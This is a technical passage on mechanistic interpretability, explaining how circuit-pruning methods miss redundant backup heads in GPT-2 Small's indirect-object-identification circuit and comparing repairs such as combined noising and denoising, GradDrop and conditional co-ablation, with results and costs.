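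Wang and colleagues' minimality test allows two such comparisons inside the IOI circuit. Removing negative name mover 11.10 alone raises the circuit's score by 0.51, and removing 10.7 alone raises it by 0.65. Removing both raises it by 1.45, more than the 1.16 that the separate effects add up to, so each head partly compensates when the other is removed, as McDougall and colleagues also found.

The S-inhibition heads, by contrast, show little sign of depending on each other or duplicating each other on balance, because their separate contributions nearly add up to their joint contribution. With all four off, the circuit scores 0.24. Switching on head 8.10 alone adds 0.77, 7.9 alone adds 0.68, 8.6 alone adds 0.62 and 7.3 alone adds 0.19, for a total of 2.26. Switching on all four together adds 2.38. Opposite interactions could still cancel out, and the full model may behave differently from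 the circuit.

### Repeat with other seeds, methods and prompts

Repeating the extraction takes more compute than any other check, because every earlier step must be repeated too. Heads that appear in only some runs are good candidates for substitutes, which the joint test can then check. Changing the method reveals more than changing the seed. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%.

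Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a method can miss the same redundant edges every time, as attribution patching tends to.

New prompts can expose gaps that no ablation on the original prompts would reveal. Wang and colleagues used their account of the IOI circuit to design prompts on which the model should fail more often, by adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" as well. As they predicted, the model preferred the wrong name more often, on 23.4% of these prompts compared with 0.7% of the originals. Adding a sentence with another "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. But on the harder prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the published analysis doesn't cover.

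Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect a circuit's faithfulness. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was consistently more faithful when the opening clause mentioned John before Mary than when it mentioned Mary first.

### Whether backups belong in a circuit

Some of these tests penalise a circuit for omitting backups, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

The case for leaving backups out of a circuit rests partly on faithfulness, which Hanna and colleagues argue is what justifies studying a circuit instead of the full model. On an ordinary prompt, the name movers are active and a fully dormant backup contributes nothing, so an explanation of that answer shouldn't credit the backup. It is also hard to know where to stop adding backups, because each further ablation may bring in more heads. The freezing experiments of Gong and colleagues suggest that much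 of the repair on IOI comes from outside the documented backup group. Some of that repair may also be a side effect of forcing the model into states it never reaches on real text.

The argument for including backup heads is that a circuit is a causal account of the model, which people will use to predict the effects of changing it. A reader given the IOI circuit without its eight backups would expect ablating the name movers to eliminate the behaviour, but it weakens it by only 5%. Wang and colleagues therefore require a circuit to stay similar to the model under ablation. The backups also matter outside ablation experiments, since Rushing and Nanda report that they sometimes move names in the intact model on more varied text.

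Much of the disagreement depends on whether the omitted head is dormant. If two redundant paths both run on every prompt, leaving one out misdescribes even the intact model, whereas leaving out a fully dormant head does not. The IOI backups fall in between, because they already contribute something in the intact model. It is sensible to list such heads separately, along with the ablation that activates them, so that readers can include or ignore them depending on their aim.

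| Aim | Is omitting a backup an error? | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the intact model on a task | Not if the backup is dormant | Run the circuit alone, and report the worst prompts |
| Predict the model after an intervention | Yes | Remove the same heads from circuit and model |
| Remove a behaviour | Yes | Remove the circuit, and compare with matched random sets |

Anyone removing a behaviour also has to check what else the removal damages. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing a circuit of heads and MLPs hurt unrelated tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. Adding backups to such a circuit could therefore make the removal more thorough but also increase the damage to other tasks.

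## Recovering the heads that pruning missed

When a circuit fails a completeness test, the next step is to find the missing heads. Pruning lightly at first, as in Gu and colleagues' hybrid method, can prevent some losses, but it can't repair a circuit that is already over-pruned. To repair one, researchers can either score the edges differently and prune again, or search the full model with part of the circuit turned off.

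### Combine noising and denoising

Noising misses redundant edges and denoising misses cooperating ones, so Chen and colleagues use both:

1. Prune with noising, as usual.
2. Prune again with denoising.
3. Adjust the settings until the two circuits have about the same number of edges.
4. Label an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did.

To get a single circuit $C$ instead of sorted edges, they minimise the sum of two errors under a sparsity target:

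$$D\big(p_G(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_G(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_C(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, $p_G$ the full model's predictions and $D$ a distance such as KL divergence. The first term is the usual faithfulness error. The second is a check that restoring everything outside the circuit on the corrupted prompt does not bring back the right answer.

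Suppose we can keep three heads in the four-head example, where A and B are redundant. Noising alone favours a circuit like A, C and D, which scores the full 4 points. Under the joint objective, leaving out B loses 3 points in the second term, because restoring B brings back 3 points. Leaving out D loses only 0.5 in each term. The joint objective therefore keeps A, B and C, which score 3.5. This circuit is more complete but slightly less faithful, because it includes B instead of D.

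The existing procedures need only small changes. ACDC adds the two increases in KL divergence and compares the sum with its threshold. Attribution patching adds a gradient from the corrupted run to the one from the clean run. Edge pruning trains two sets of masks separately and averages them, because the gradients of the two terms can interfere. The modified procedures take at most twice as much compute as the originals, and the user doesn't need to know any part of the circuit beforehand.

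### What equal edge counts assume

Chen and colleagues recommend equal edge counts because they found the labels most reliable when the noising circuit had 1.03 to 1.12 times as many edges as the denoising circuit.

Making the noising and denoising circuits the same size assumes that there are as many AND edges as OR edges, because the noising circuit consists of AND and ADDER edges and the denoising circuit consists of OR and ADDER edges. The near-equal numbers of AND and OR edges in the circuits from ACDC and edge pruning may therefore partly reflect the choice of equal sizes.

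In the four-head example, if each circuit keeps two heads, noising keeps C and D while denoising keeps A and B. The procedure would then label C and D as AND, although they are ADDER. Using the same cut-off of 0.4 points for both circuits would sort all four heads correctly, with two in the noising circuit and four in the denoising one. Important labels are worth confirming by ablating the edges separately and together.

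### More complete, but not more faithful

To test completeness, Chen and colleagues removed each circuit from GPT-2 Small and measured how much the model's predictions on IOI changed. The table gives this change as KL divergence, and a larger value means a more complete circuit. The uncertainty is about 0.1 in nearly every case.

| Procedure | Edges | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
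| ACDC | 100 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Attribution patching | 100 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Edge pruning | 100 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Edge pruning | 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

Attribution patching gains the most, as expected, because it is the only procedure that misses every member of an OR relation. Edge pruning's gains at these sizes are within the uncertainty. Denoising alone produces most of the improvement in every row, so the main reason to combine it with noising is to keep the cooperating edges that faithfulness requires.

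The team also tried Wang and colleagues' test, which removes the same nodes from the circuit and the model. Across 30 random sets of two to five nodes, the average gap between the two was 0.3 for the combined method and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the three procedures that used only noising.

Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and edge pruning. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better than existing ones. For attribution patching, however, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising ones.

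The combination still misses a fully dormant backup, whose output is close to zero on both prompts.

### Correct the gradient

Attribution patching can also miss a head because two effects cancel in its gradient. Suppose A suppresses its backup, B, so that B writes $1 - A$, and the score is $3(A + B) + 0.5C + 0.5D$. Increasing A by 1 adds 3 to the score directly and subtracts 3 through B, so A's gradient is 0.

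Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction called GradDrop as part of a method named AtP*. Gong and colleagues implemented it for whole heads as follows:

1. For each layer, run a backward pass that blocks the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream but lets it pass along the stream itself.
2. In each pass, multiply every head's gradient by its output and take the absolute value for each prompt.
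3. Add up the results and divide by the number of layers minus one. (Blocking a head's own layer always gives that head a score of zero.)

If the example were part of a 12-layer model with B in a later layer than A, blocking B's layer would reveal A's direct effect of 3. The other passes would still give 0, so A's final score would be $3/11$, or about 0.27, which is below the 0.5 that C and D receive. B would score 0 because its output is 0, so GradDrop can give a suppressed primary head a nonzero score without finding the backup.

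GradDrop also doesn't help with two redundant heads that are always on, because blocking a layer doesn't change their zero gradients. AtP* includes a separate correction for saturated attention, but that correction acts on queries and keys, so it didn't apply to the whole-head outputs that Gong and colleagues scored.

GradDrop did only slightly better than plain attribution patching on the eight IOI backup heads, and none of its top eight heads was a documented backup. GradDrop needs 12 forward and 12 backward passes in GPT-2 Small instead of one of each.

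Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) proposed interaction-aware backpropagation, which changes the gradient calculation to account for interactions between components. Gong and colleagues mention it as another way to correct distortions caused by self-repair, but do not include it in their comparison.

### Remove a known set and rescore

Conditional co-ablation looks for backups in the state where they matter. The user supplies a set $S$ of heads already known to do a job, such as the name movers, and the procedure searches for heads that become more important once $S$ is gone:

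1. Run the intact model on a few dozen prompts and record the logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate each head $u$ outside $S$ alone. Its effect is $\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
3. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the new logits, $z_S$.
4. With $S$ still off, ablate each head again. Its effect is now $\delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.
5. Rank the heads by how much the size of their effect grew, $\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$.

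Gong and colleagues measure the size of logit changes $v$ with the Fisher metric, which here amounts to a variance. They compute $\mathcal{E}(v)$ by taking the variance of $v$ across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averaging over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally therefore counts as zero. The procedure requires neither correct answers nor gradients.

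Suppose the score in the original four-head example is the logit difference between two names, ignoring all other tokens. A score of 4 gives the right name a probability of 98.2%, so an ablation that changes the score by $d$ has size $0.982 \times 0.018 \times d^2$, or about $0.018d^2$. In the table, A is the known set, and the last row replaces the redundant pair with a cooperating one.

| Head | Fall in score, A on | Fall in score, A off | Growth in size |
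|---|---|---|---|
| B, redundant with A | 0 | 3 | +0.16 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, cooperating with A | 3 | 0 | −0.16 |

The redundant head rises to the top of the ranking, and an independent head stays at zero however large its effect. The cooperating head falls to the bottom, so the heads at the negative end may be the ones that depended on the removed set. Gong and colleagues use only the positive end.

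### Finding the IOI backups

The team removed the three name movers from GPT-2 Small and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a random documented backup head ranks above a random other head. A random ranking would give 0.5. The last column is based on the difference between the two states.

| Way of scoring a head | Intact model only | After removal only | Growth |
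|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Integrated gradients in the intact model reached only 0.581. Comparing scores from before and after the removal helps far more than choosing a better score for either state. Rescoring only after the removal isn't enough, because it also picks out heads that were important all along.

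Attribution patching in both states is useful for large models because it gets most of the benefit of 283 ablation runs from about two forward and two backward passes. It requires a task measure such as the logit difference, and it can misjudge the effect of a full ablation.

Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking puts only four of the eight backups in its top eight and about six in its top 20. Some of the other heads near the top may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list, but the top-ranked heads need further tests before a user accepts them.

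The size of the measured improvement depends on the type of ablation. The results above use zero ablation. With mean ablation, conditional co-ablation reached 0.974, but ranking heads by single ablations in the intact model also improved, from 0.603 to 0.753. Holding the LayerNorm statistics fixed raised the zero-ablation result to 0.983, mostly by removing growth in heads that weren't backups.

The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set from attention patterns, copying behaviour and contributions in the intact model. Three of its five heads were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so the circularity doesn't explain the result.

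### Choosing the set to remove

Conditional co-ablation depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and chose the 16 groups that best matched the name movers in depth and in their effects on the task and the output. Removing these groups instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Damaging the model to a similar degree is therefore not enough to expose the backups.

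Removing another part of the IOI circuit didn't work well either. The S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.688 and the induction heads 0.359.

Leaving relevant heads out of the removed set does less harm than including unrelated ones. Removing one name mover gave 0.94, as good as removing all three. Removing one unrelated head along with all three name movers lowered the result to 0.92, and removing four unrelated heads with them lowered it to 0.74. Starting with one or two heads is therefore better than removing the whole pruned circuit when the heads' roles are uncertain.

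The user can start with a single head only if pruning left part of the mechanism in the circuit. If pruning has removed every member of a redundant group, as attribution patching does with A and B in the four-head example, the user may have no suitable set of heads to remove. In that case, combining noising and denoising is a better first repair.

### Putting the heads back

Gong and colleagues next added their top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They removed the name movers from both this circuit and the full model and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. They used the gap between the two drops to measure incompleteness.

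| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight by growth | 0.24 |
| With the top eight by effect after removal | 0.18 |

The best result comes from a control that ranks heads only by their effect after the name movers are removed. On average, just one of its eight heads is a documented backup. This version of the completeness test removes only one set of heads, so a circuit can pass if its response to that removal is the right size, even if the response has the wrong cause.

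The team therefore also removed the selected heads and the name movers from the full model, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. On each prompt, the logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the control. An error of 0.99 is large, because removing the name movers and documented backups lowers the average logit difference by only 1.30, though Gong and colleagues call the match close. The advantage over random heads is also modest. The match was closer across the whole output distribution, where the KL divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

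Two other measures of growth found the documented backups more reliably. Dividing a head's effect after the removal by its effect before, instead of subtracting, gave an AUC of 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20. The improvement over subtraction was not statistically significant, and division becomes unstable when the original effect is close to zero, as it is for B. Ranking heads by the growth in their direct contribution to the logit difference gave an AUC of 0.971, but this requires knowing the right and wrong answers.

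### Results beyond the name movers

Only the IOI circuit has a documented list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues needed another target for other mechanisms. They removed a set of heads, then froze each remaining head in turn, as they had frozen the IOI backups, to measure how much of the compensation for the removed heads came from that head.

They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads in GPT-2 Small, with three prompt formats each. The rank correlation between growth and repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean was only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). The mean by role was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate token heads. Growth therefore only weakly predicts how much a typical head contributes to repair, even for name movers. It may still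 identify the few strongest backups, which a correlation over all the heads would largely hide.

The team also tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and the ten heads that a given score ranked highest, then measured the loss on repeated sequences. The table gives this loss as a multiple of the loss when the ten heads were chosen at random.

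| Model | Growth | Single ablation | GradDrop | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
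| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Growth beat random heads in every model, but so did the other scores in the table. When each model family is weighted equally, growth averages 6.70 and GradDrop 6.86. Qwen dominates both averages. Without it, growth averages 3.55, behind GradDrop at 3.76 and single ablation at 4.41.

The test also counts selecting any head that matters for repeated sequences as a success, whether or not that head is a backup. It shows that conditional co-ablation can run on larger models and select relevant heads, but not that it finds backup heads in those models better than a simpler score would.

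### The cost of testing every pair

Conditional co-ablation needs two runs for each candidate head, plus one for the removed set and one for the intact model. A run is one pass over the whole set of prompts. The name movers require 284 runs in total. With 48 prompts on one GPU, Gong and colleagues needed 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. On IOI, even 16 prompts gave an AUC of 0.931.

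Testing every pair of heads would remove the need for a known set. For GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, this means 144 single ablations and 10,296 double ones, or 10,440 runs in total, about 37 times as many. At the speed Gong and colleagues measured, this would take only about three and a half minutes. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs, which would take about 26 hours. Testing every pair of edges is much less practical, because GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, which would take roughly four months.

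Pair testing can miss larger groups, but this mattered little for the IOI backups. A version of conditional co-ablation that used only the interactions between each candidate and each individual name mover reached an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full version. It also took 567 runs, twice as many as the full version, so pair testing makes sense only when no set of heads is already known.

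Shapley averaging takes larger groups into account without needing to know them in advance. It switches the heads on one at a time in a random order, records how much each one adds, and averages over many orders. In the four-head example, it gives the same scores as integrated gradients, 1.5 each for A and B and 0.5 each for C and D. A and B would also get 1.5 each if they cooperated, so the average doesn't distinguish redundancy from cooperation or identify a head's partner. Like integrated gradients, it splits credit among copies, so the members of a large redundant group can rank below C and D.

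An exact calculation requires all $2^{144}$ subsets of heads, but sampling orders of the heads gives an estimate. With 100 orders, GPT-2 Small needs about 14,400 runs, and the standard error for A in the example is 0.15. That is precise enough to separate 1.5 from 0.5, but not to rank heads with similar values.

| Procedure | Cost for GPT-2 Small's heads | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
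| Noising and denoising | up to twice the original pruning | corrupted prompts | misses fully dormant backups |
| GradDrop | 12 forward and 12 backward passes | a task measure | misses most backups |
| Attribution patching in two states | about 2 forward and 2 backward passes | a known set and a task measure | only estimates each effect |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 runs | a known set | misses backups for other sets |
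| Every pair | 10,440 runs | a task measure | can miss groups of three or more |
| Shapley averaging, 100 orders | about 14,400 runs | a task measure | doesn't identify partners |

### An order of work for a limited budget

No study has tested these repairs in sequence. The order below starts with the cheapest steps and leaves the broad searches until last:

1. If the circuit came from attribution patching, add the gradient from the corrupted run and prune again. This costs little and gave the largest improvement in completeness.
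2. Choose one or two heads from the circuit that clearly do the same job. Leave out any head whose role is doubtful.
3. Remove them and rescore the other heads. For models of up to about 8 billion parameters, exact ablations take minutes. For larger ones, use attribution patching in both states, then ablate the top 20 candidates exactly, which takes 41 runs.
4. Ablate the chosen heads, the best candidates, and both groups together. Keep the candidates if the joint effect is clearly larger than the sum of the two separate effects, and if random groups of the same size don't show the same excess.
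5. Add the remaining candidates to the circuit, labelled as backups for the heads removed in step 2. Then repeat the completeness test that the circuit failed, using new prompts.
6. If a gap remains, repeat steps 2 to 5 for another role. The single ablations from step 3 are reusable, so covering all six IOI roles other than the backups would take 996 runs in GPT-2 Small.
7. If the circuit still fails, test every pair of heads in a small model. In a large one, pair the circuit's heads only with heads that ranked highly in an earlier step.
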